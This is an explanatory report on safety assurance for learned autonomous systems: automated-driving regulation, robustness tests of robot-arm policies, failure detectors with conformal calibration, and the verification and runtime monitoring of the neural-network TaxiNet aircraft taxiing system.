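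According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told a UN session in March that the rules, which set no crash rate to beat, rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The idea of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. A company might model an attentive driver's reactions or use crash data from a selected group of human drivers.

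This flexibility makes sense because a fixed list of tests would go out of date, and companies would tune their cars to pass it. But it also means that the officials who read the safety cases need enough expertise to notice when a claim is missing from an argument that the manufacturer knows far better than they do.

Work on the gaps has begun. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 which found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them. Another British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, the problem that stranded Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. Japan wants the group to consider systems in which a single neural network handles everything from perception to steering, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system crashed.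 The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules as a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

The monitoring requirement may be the most useful, particularly if regulators do not have to wait for crashes. A European Commission paper on the same list tested warning signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. They would not reveal every problem, though. For example, measuring the distance to the vehicle ahead would not detect a robotaxi driving down an empty closed lane.

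The United States has no equivalent federal rule. NHTSA last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017 and is now revising it, according to its notice *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The revised guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on work zones, remote assistance, emergency responders and what a vehicle does after a crash, all of which have caused trouble for robotaxis since 2023.

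### Average risk or competence in each situation

A driverless fleet might injure far fewer people than human drivers do but handle one foreseeable situation badly. People who judge by average risk would keep it on the road. Others think a company should first have to show that its cars drive competently in every situation it can foresee.

Kalra and another RAND researcher, Groves, made the case for average risk in RAND's 2017 report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. They modelled the effects of introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, and compared this with waiting years for much safer ones. They found that an earlier release could prevent more harm, because each year of delay leaves the driving to people who drink, speed and look at their phones.

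It is hard to show that a car is slightly safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that its death rate is 10% below the human one would take roughly 22 billion miles of driving, about 80 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. The argument for deploying driverless cars is therefore weakest for the slightly safer car it was meant to support, because nobody could identify such a car in advance. It is much stronger for a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes.

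One argument for requiring competence in each situation is that a serious fault can barely change the average crash rate. Suppose a fleet's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and injure someone in ten of every million encounters, while human drivers do so in one. The cars would be ten times as dangerous as human drivers to children getting off a bus. But the fault would add only 0.0009 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer per million miles than human drivers overall. The fault would not show up in crash statistics, and the children who bear the extra risk may never ride in a robotaxi.

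People don't excuse a person's dangerous behavior because their average record is good. A bus driver with a spotless record who starts ignoring red lights still has to stop at them. The California DMV applied much the same reasoning to closed freeway lanes. Koopman did too when he proposed that a car should never move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby.

Applied strictly, though, this standard would keep every driverless car off the road, because nobody can list all foreseeable situations or prove competence in each. Enforcing it could also cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose a regulator grounded a fleet that drives two million miles a week because of the hypothetical school-bus fault. If average human drivers took over those trips, a month's pause would cause about 27 extra injury crashes and prevent about 0.01 crashes near a bus.

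Those figures are a reason not to ground the fleet, but a regulator could still require a remedy. Keeping the cars away from school routes for two hours a day would remove most of the danger and little of the benefit. A regulator that can impose such narrow limits rarely has to choose between the two standards, so they conflict less in practice than the argument suggests. Average risk is a good guide to whether a fleet should operate at all, and competence in each situation is a better guide to where and when it should.

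Such limits work only for situations that somebody has identified. School buses, floods and roadworks appear in ordinary driving manuals, so it is reasonable to demand evidence about each before a car carries passengers. Nobody can demand a test for a situation that nobody has listed, so there the public depends on the car's general record and on how soon the company notices the first failure.

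## Robot arms with learned policies in changed scenes

Researchers who work on robot arms can deliberately change a scene thousands of times in simulation and count the failures, whereas driverless car companies discover many situations they hadn't listed only when a car meets one. Many of these arms now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. Engineers call the behaviour it has learned a policy. Because nobody can test an arm in every kitchen or workshop beforehand, some researchers also train a second, much smaller network to raise an alarm when a task is going wrong.

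### From images to movement

Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, so it learns to imitate the movements paired with each image and instruction.

While the robot is working, the model receives the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the arm's current position. It produces a command, typically seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) used a simulator in which one command can move the hand at most 5 cm along each axis, so even moving a bowl to a plate takes dozens of commands.

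Many models predict a short series of commands at once, called a chunk, though OpenVLA, an older open-source model, predicts one command at a time. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used a model called π0 that predicts 50 commands. The robot carried out the first five, the cameras took new images, and the model predicted another 50. Predicting more commands than the robot carries out helps keep the motion smooth, and the frequent new images let the model correct its errors, but only if it interprets those images properly.

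### Seven changes to a familiar task

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. By 2025, several VLA models had success rates above 95% on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes in seven ways and retested ten models. The table gives the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

| Change | What the researchers varied | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
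|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot | Starting position of the arm's joints | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | Textures of the room and the table | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 79.4% | 76.7% |
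| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. That is fair for a camera turned by two degrees, but an installer would notice that some cameras were twice as far away as before or had moved up to 75 degrees around the scene. The drops in performance when the robot's starting position changed are more worrying, because an arm in ordinary use will often begin a task wherever the last one ended.

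Further tests suggested that some models had memorised much of what they appeared to understand. Adding unrelated objects to the table barely affected several of them, but moving the target object caused large drops in success. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without the instruction as with it. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to repeat the movement they had learned for the original target. A good score on reworded instructions can therefore mean that the model hardly uses the instruction.

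Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *SAFECAST*. When they told π0 to put a bowl anywhere *except* on the plate where it had learned to put it, its success rate fell from the nineties to the fifties, in percent.

In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues found that two changes together lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would predict. Suppose one change alone cuts success from 100% to 80% and another alone cuts it to 60%. If the effects were independent, success with both changes would be 48%, but the real figure would tend to be lower. Testing each change separately would therefore make the robot look safer than it is. The same could happen with a robotaxi tested separately on dark traffic lights and police hand signals.

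### How newer models compare

Models had improved a good deal by the summer of 2026. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released systems on the same changed scenes, three times each. Two were "world-action models", which also use a learned model of how a scene will develop. The best of the six systems, π0.5, had an average success rate of 85.31% over the changes that did not involve language, of which there were also six. With a changed camera it succeeded 70.6% of the time, while Fei and colleagues had measured 13.8% for its predecessor, π0, on their final set of test scenes.

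The pattern of weaknesses had not changed much. Across the six systems, success averaged 58.26% with a changed camera and 60.35% with a changed robot, but 95.42% with changed light. Wang and colleagues could confirm for only three of the systems that they had followed the intended test procedure. Those three average about 60% for the camera and 95% for light, so the gap does not depend on the less certain results.

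Scores on the unchanged LIBERO tasks were almost no help in predicting how the systems would perform in changed scenes. All six systems scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on the unchanged tasks, but the one with the highest score dropped to 40.2% when the camera was changed.

Training on more viewpoints can largely repair the weakness, at least in simulation. Fei and colleagues took a version of OpenVLA-OFT and trained it further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, well above any of the six systems that Wang and colleagues tested a year later. (Other researchers have adapted a model's visual features to new viewpoints instead, as Zhu and colleagues mention.)

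However, the same automated process generated the training scenes and the test scenes, so 92.8% measures how well the model handles kinds of change it was trained on. The extra training on more varied data helped much less with the arm's starting position, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

All of these results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues warn against using their scores to justify leaving a physical robot unsupervised, because the tests don't account for how hard a robot hits things or how close people are to it.

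### Why a moved camera does more harm than changed light

A policy has to use an object's position in the camera image to work out where the hand should go. If the camera stayed in one place throughout training, the policy can learn a shortcut that links each position in the image to a fixed hand position, which fails when somebody moves the camera.

Suppose the camera is one metre from a cup and someone turns it slightly to one side. The cup shifts in the image as if it had moved sideways by

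1 m × tan(2°) ≈ 3.5 cm

for a turn of two degrees, and by nearly 18 cm for a turn of ten degrees. An arm that relies on the shortcut will reach for a cup that is not there. It could still succeed if the policy compared the position of the hand with that of the cup, because both shift together in the image. A policy trained with a fixed camera has had little reason to learn that comparison.

New lighting alters the colours and shadows, but the cup stays in the same part of the image and requires the same movement. In the terms used earlier for distribution shift, new lighting mainly changes *p(x)*, the mix of images. Moving the camera also changes the relation between *x* and *y*, because a cup in the same part of the image now requires a different movement. Wang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their results. It also fits the worse performance seen when the robot is changed,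 since the same image then no longer corresponds to the same joint movements.

A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, partly explains why some models tolerate changes in lighting. It records the object from close up, where changes in the room's lighting matter less. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. Models without a wrist camera often performed badly in new lighting. OpenVLA's success rate, for example, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%.

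The wrist camera also helps when the main camera is moved, because it is attached to the hand and its view isn't affected. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Camera placement can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

### How the SAFE detector works

Even a well-trained policy will sometimes fail in a new scene, so early detection is useful. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a detector to do this. They note that vision-language-action (VLA) models succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones, which makes it impractical to collect failures and train a separate detector for every task.

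SAFE starts with the policy's hidden features, the numbers the network computes internally before it produces a command. OpenVLA has 4,096 of them in its final layer. When Gu and colleagues plotted the features from one simulated test in two dimensions, those from failing runs of quite different tasks clustered in the same region. In one example, the features stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot.

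A small network of one or two layers then turns the features into a failure score. The researchers train it on complete runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. In one version, the network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up these values as the run goes on. Each prediction takes less than a millisecond, so the detector hardly slows the robot down.

Because the values accumulate over a run, the detector needs a threshold that changes with time. Suppose a successful run gets 0.1 at each prediction and a failing run gets 0.5, so that after ten predictions their totals are 1 and 5. A fixed threshold of 4 would catch the failing run, but the successful one would also reach it after 40 predictions. SAFE instead compares each total with the totals that successful runs had reached by the same moment, plus a margin.

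If the score crosses the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The features are available before the robot carries out its next commands (the next five for π0 in the set-up described above), so the alarm can in principle stop them.

The policy's confidence in its own commands is a much poorer guide to whether it will fail. Like the image classifiers in the first section, a policy can be confident when it is wrong. Gu and colleagues tested four measures of this confidence, and on new tasks the measures scored between 54 and 62 on a scale where 50 is chance.

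### Calibrating the alarm with 19 successful runs

The margin determines how often the detector interrupts a robot that is doing well. SAFE sets it by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses successful runs kept apart from training. Rajaprakash and colleagues had 19 such runs for one of their real-robot tests.

In a simplified version, an engineer reduces each run to one number: the furthest its failure score ever rose above the average for successful runs. Using the worst moment matters because a run has many chances to cross the threshold. The engineer then sorts the 19 numbers. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the margin is the number with rank

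(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18,

that is, the 18th smallest.

If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes that run in advance from the other 19, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top two places. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how well the detector works, which is why the method is popular.

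The 10% limit on false alarms applies to the average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected. About one set in twelve will produce a margin with a true false-alarm rate above 20%. With only 14 runs, the engineer would have to use the highest of the 14 numbers, so a single odd run could set the margin. With fewer than nine, no finite margin can guarantee the 10% limit.

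More importantly, the limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed failures. After calibration, a detector that gave every run a random score would raise an alarm in 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs. It would meet the guarantee while missing 90% of failures. Engineers can learn how many failures a detector catches only by testing it on failures.

The guarantee from conformal calibration also depends on the new run resembling the calibration runs, so it is least reliable in changed scenes, where people most want a warning. If the lighting, the objects or the task changes, successful runs may score higher and set off more false alarms, while failing runs may score lower and be missed more often.

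### SAFE on tasks it had not seen

Gu and colleagues tested this by training and calibrating SAFE on some tasks and using it on others. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50.

In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78.0 on new tasks, against 73.9 for the best alternative. On a real arm, the researchers recorded 780 runs of 13 tasks, half of them failures, and held back three tasks at a time. SAFE scored 86.8 on the familiar tasks but only 64.2 on the new ones. At 64.2, the detector ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order, though the alternatives did worse. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks produced more varied failures because the tasks themselves were more varied. The map of hidden features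 showed no clear failure region for the real tasks.

False alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five sets of tests. The researchers had calibrated the detector on familiar tasks, so the guarantee did not cover new ones. The excess false alarms therefore do not mean that they calibrated it incorrectly.

Some of SAFE's early warnings are also ambiguous. In one simulated test, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It was probably responding to a scene or task in which the policy often fails. That is useful to know before the robot starts, but the result does not show that SAFE would detect a cup slipping out of the gripper.

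### When always predicting failure scores higher

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE under broader changes, including clutter, new objects, new lighting and different starting positions. They also built an improved version, SAFECAST. They added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions, ran the policy again, and used the new runs to train and calibrate SAFECAST. This was meant to make the calibration runs more like those in later use.

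They reported a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failures that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The figures below are averages over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%. The first column of numbers is for a detector that always predicts failure.

| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
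|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four tests, but on the real arm with π0, always predicting failure beat both. The reason is that failures were common and F1 gives no credit for leaving a successful run alone. The score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. A rule that always predicts failure has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.58, so its F1 is

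2 × 0.58 × 1 / (0.58 + 1) ≈ 0.73.

Such a rule is useless in practice because it would stop the robot on every attempt, so the comparison does not show that SAFE and SAFECAST are worse than nothing. But an F1 score means little without the simplest possible rule's score on the same runs. In the simulated OpenVLA test, for instance, SAFECAST's 0.87 looks high but is only 0.04 above that rule's score.

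The results at a 10% false-alarm limit say more about practical use, and they are discouraging for SAFE. On the real arm with π0 its F1 was 0.169. A detector that raised alarms in a random 10% of runs would have got

2 × 0.58 × 0.10 / (0.58 + 0.10) ≈ 0.17.

SAFE thus did about as well as chance there, and probably missed around nine failures in ten. SAFECAST reached 0.303, which corresponds to catching roughly one failure in five. Calibration used only 14 successful runs from the original conditions, so these figures might improve with more, though a small workshop that installs an arm may not have many more.

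Both papers also report ROC-AUC, but SAFE's 64.2 on a real arm can't be compared with the 0.26 that Rajaprakash and colleagues give for SAFE with π0. Gu and colleagues considered every possible threshold, while Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the area only over the false-alarm limits they tried, which can leave out part of the curve. Their method gives 0 to a detector that always predicts failure, whereas the usual calculation would give it 0.5.

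Adding more kinds of change to the training runs does not necessarily help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added coloured tables, different lamps and instructions in the passive voice, the larger mixture generally did worse than the original distracting objects and reworded instructions. They also acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee when a robot meets a change outside the set.

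### Unfamiliar scenes and the moment of failure

A detector that raised an alarm whenever a scene looked unfamiliar would give many false alarms. Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in scenes altered by the seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus, and 751 of the runs succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with a new object layout to 77.5% with a changed camera.

The VLA-Scope system judges scene changes and failure risk separately. Before the arm moves, it uses the first image and the instruction to decide whether the scene has changed and how. As the run goes on, it estimates the risk of failure from the arm's commands and the policy's hidden features.

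The system detected all 200 camera changes, but only 61% of the changed layouts. Camera changes did the most harm and were the easiest to detect, and a person can often correct them by putting the camera back. This is the most practical result in the study, although the system had learned from examples of the same seven kinds of change it was tested on and might miss others.

After 60 commands, VLA-Scope's risk estimates had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for SAFE on the same runs. Its usefulness depends heavily on how engineers turn the estimates into alarms:

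| Rule after 60 commands | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The current risk is at least 50% | 70.7% | 12.5% |
| The risk has reached 50% at any time so far | 83.5% | 50.7% |

A robot following the second rule would stop permanently at its first alarm, and would have abandoned half of the runs that were going to succeed. Many of the alarms were temporary. In one run, for example, the arm paused briefly while grasping an object and then completed the task. SAFE's calibration accounts for temporary alarms by using the worst moment of each successful run, whereas the 50% threshold here is fixed.

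Ma and colleagues identified another source of badly timed alarms. SAFE learns from data in which every moment of a failed run is labelled as a failure, even if the first half went perfectly. The team had people mark when things went wrong in a small share of the runs, the ones a preliminary detector was most uncertain about. With π0, this raised the score for telling good moments from bad ones on new tasks from 76.6 to 90.5, and the score for whole runs from 67.7 to 81.8. It did not help with whole runs of OpenVLA on new tasks, where the comparable version of their detector scored 50.3, which is chance.

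The models also fail in different ways. In tests, π0 tended to repeat an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST swung the arm about, and OpenVLA often froze. If a robot's policy is replaced, its failure detector will therefore probably need to be trained and calibrated again.

### What the arm should do after an alarm

Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help. None of the four detector studies tested whether any of these responses prevents harm or helps the robot complete the task. They scored the detectors on recorded runs that had continued to the end regardless of alarms.

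The right response to an alarm depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be correct. Of the runs that Zhu and colleagues collected, 46% failed, and about 83% of the alarms under the first rule in the table were right. If the same detector watched a robot that failed in only 5% of its runs, 23% of its alarms would be right, for the same reason that most of the parcel robot's warnings were false. A usually reliable robot should therefore begin with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false.

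When the scene may have changed, most arms should pause with the motors on. An arm bolted to a bench can hold its position, unlike a two-legged robot, and pausing gives it time to take new images and check whether the camera has moved. But an arm that is pouring should first turn the jug upright, and one that is pressing against something should reduce the force before it holds still.

If the alarm persists, the arm can retrace its last few movements. Those positions were clear a moment ago, and retracing them does not rely on the policy, which may be unreliable in the current scene. But a person may have reached into the space since then, and an arm that has hooked a drawer handle will pull the drawer with it. The arm should therefore retreat slowly and stop if it meets resistance.

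It makes sense for the robot to retry once or twice, especially from a slightly different position, but not indefinitely, since π0 often failed by repeating the same grasp. If the retries fail, the robot should ask a person for help and show them the images and the kind of change it has detected. A company with many arms in one building should also plan for a change that affects them all, such as new lighting, because the requests for help could arrive together, as Waymo's did during a blackout.

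A failure detector cannot replace limits on speed, force and reach, because an arm can hit someone before the detector's score rises. A separate controller has to enforce those limits, as with the backup controller on the self-taxiing aircraft in the next section. A detector trained on task success also won't raise an alarm when the arm successfully puts a metal bowl in a microwave, the kind of hazard that proposals for household robots try to address.

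## An aircraft steered by a neural network, with a backup controller

The failure detectors studied for robot arms only raised an alarm. For an experimental aircraft, engineers also built a system that could slow or stop the aircraft when the neural network guiding it was wrong. Other researchers tried to prove that a small version of the network would keep the aircraft on the runway.

Boeing developed the network, called TaxiNet, for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ground operations, which include taxiing, account for more than 10% of deaths in commercial aviation, according to Boeing (2025).

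A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller uses both numbers to steer back towards the line. Like Ingenuity's flight controller, it cannot detect a wrong estimate. If TaxiNet's estimate is always three metres too far to the left, the controller will hold the aircraft three metres to the right of the line.

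### Dim light, shadows and a crossing runway

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this in a flight simulator in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The Boeing engineers on the team did not at first tell their university colleagues which images they had used for training, so the testers had to find the gaps themselves.

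The researchers ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and then required it to stay there. The aircraft succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Few real taxi runs begin 30 degrees off course, so these figures don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary use.

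Two of the causes were easy to explain. TaxiNet performed badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crossed and hid the painted lines. (Tyre marks, which one might expect to confuse it, had a negligible effect.)

The third cause was the aircraft's own shadow. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did well at noon but poorly at two or three in the afternoon, even though the runway was bright and clearly visible. Heavy cloud worsened its performance at 8 a.m. but improved it at 2 p.m. The researchers noticed that the shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. These failures would have fallen within an operational design domain limited to daylight and good weather.

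The team then gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of TaxiNet's estimates and repeated the failed runs. Every one succeeded, so the network was responsible for all the failures. Retraining it on more varied images helped considerably:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
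| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still typically strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The team also trained the 82% version further with added images of the crossing, but its success rate fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

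### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Even thousands of simulations leave some conditions untested. Formal verification aims to cover them by proving a property for every starting position in a range. This is hard when the input is a picture. A picture of only 8 by 16 grey pixels contains 128 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two gives 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most would look like static, and nobody can specify in terms of pixel values which ones look like a runway.

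In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error, plus two numbers that vary details such as which part of a dashed line is in view. They connected this generator to the network that reads the pictures. The combined network had four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verification tools.

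The proof then works on a grid:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Mark a starting cell as safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway.

The cross-track error *p* changes in each step according to

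*p* ← *p* + *v* Δ*t* sin *θ*,

where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the length of the step and *θ* the heading error. At 5 m/s and 10 degrees off course, for instance, the aircraft moves sideways at about 0.87 m/s. The calculation always rounds outwards to whole cells, so it may include movements that could never happen. A cell marked safe is therefore really safe for the generated pictures, while an unmarked cell is only unproven.

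Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway wherever it started between the runway's edges, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. If it started no more than 10 degrees off course, it would be near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covered a much smaller network and a narrower set of pictures than the simulations in which TaxiNet left the runway, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that the researchers had reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and restricted its two extra inputs after finding that extreme values produced odd pictures.

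Katz and colleagues checked the generator by measuring how closely it could reproduce each of its training images. This check can detect a generator that has learned only some of those images, as an early version had, but not whether the images themselves lack an afternoon shadow or a crossing runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

Verification methods have improved since then, and the small taxi network is still a test problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built an image generator whose extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, so researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. For the taxi problem, even a version with 50,000 adjustable parameters reproduced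 unseen simulated images better than the original generator, which has 2.76 million.

The same researchers also studied a car that has to brake for an obstacle. An earlier method could not determine whether 38% of 10,000 groups of starting conditions were safe. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. However, they acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

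Another approach leaves the images out of the analysis. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out what has to be true of TaxiNet's estimates for the rest of the system to be safe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a statistical model of perception from recorded runs, derives a guarantee from it, and then checks the guarantee against data from a deployment setting. The taxi proof lacked this last check, so it provided verification but not validation.

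### Monitors and brakes for TaxiNet

Darren Cofer, of the aerospace company Collins, and his colleagues designed their system assuming that the network would sometimes be wrong. Aviation rules require developers to show that an aircraft's software does what its requirements state and nothing else. This is very difficult with a trained network, because nobody can trace its millions of numbers to particular requirements. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) therefore describes runtime assurance, in which conventional components limit what the network can cause the aircraft to do.

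Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity from satellite signals | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |

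A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and orders it to maintain normal speed, slow down or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping.

Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and also shortens the stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline at 5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 6.25 metres to stop and moves 1.1 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it needs 1.6 metres and moves only 0.3 metres sideways, so it can safely keep moving closer to the edge.

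To test the system, the engineers used badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon they ran one trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations with defects the engineers had chosen, and Cofer's slides give no failure rate. But there is good reason to expect the monitors to catch failures with other causes too, because they measure the aircraft's position regardless of why the network made a mistake.

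The crossing runway would be a harder test than either demonstration. The vision monitor relies on the same painted lines as the network and might lose them in the same place. The GPS monitor would still work, but it estimates position by adding up velocities, so its error builds up until the vision monitor resets it. A velocity error of 5 cm/s would produce a position error of 1.5 metres after 30 seconds, which is Boeing's entire allowance.

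Halting is also a poor fallback if another aircraft is about to land on the runway. The team wanted to avoid unnecessary stops, but none of the three commands lets the aircraft leave the runway.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a later demonstration needed a more capable backup. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. A selector predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, then chooses between the routes. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm cell.

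### When the backup has to take over

Both demonstrations follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It pairs a complex controller, which does the job well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. The simple controller does the job less well, or only brings the machine to a safe stop. A third component switches control between them. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, applies the same idea, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind its second revision.

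The system has to switch to the simple backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. Engineers work out the states from which it can do this, called recoverable states. They let the complex controller continue only if the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the complex controller does before then. Waiting until something is visibly wrong can be too late, as on Ingenuity's Flight 71, when a gentle landing was no longer possible.

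A wheeled robot moving towards a wall at 2 m/s, for example, covers 0.6 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to react. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, or 1.6 metres in total. A safety filter, which checks each command and replaces unsafe ones, must therefore command the stop at least 1.6 metres from the wall.

In symbols, let *x* be the robot's state, which here consists of its distance *d* from the wall and its speed *v*. Let *τ* be the reaction time and *b* the braking deceleration. The safety margin is

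*h*(*x*) = *d* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*b*).

The recoverable states are those where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The function *h* is called a barrier function because the filter is meant to keep the robot from crossing the boundary where *h* is zero.

A filter that waited for the last moment would brake hard every time. A common form of the barrier condition also limits how quickly the robot may use up its margin:

*h*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(*x*ₜ).

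Here *x*ₜ is the current state, *x*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted state after the proposed command takes effect, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. If *γ* is 0.1 and the margin is one metre, a command may reduce it by at most 10 centimetres. The robot therefore slows down gradually as it approaches the wall.

If the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 0.6 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.6 metres to stop. A filter that still uses the old value of *b* calculates a margin of zero at 1.6 metres and lets the robot get that close, but the true margin there is −1 metre. The robot brakes as hard as it can and still hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1) ≈ 1.4 m/s, even though the filter followed its rule.

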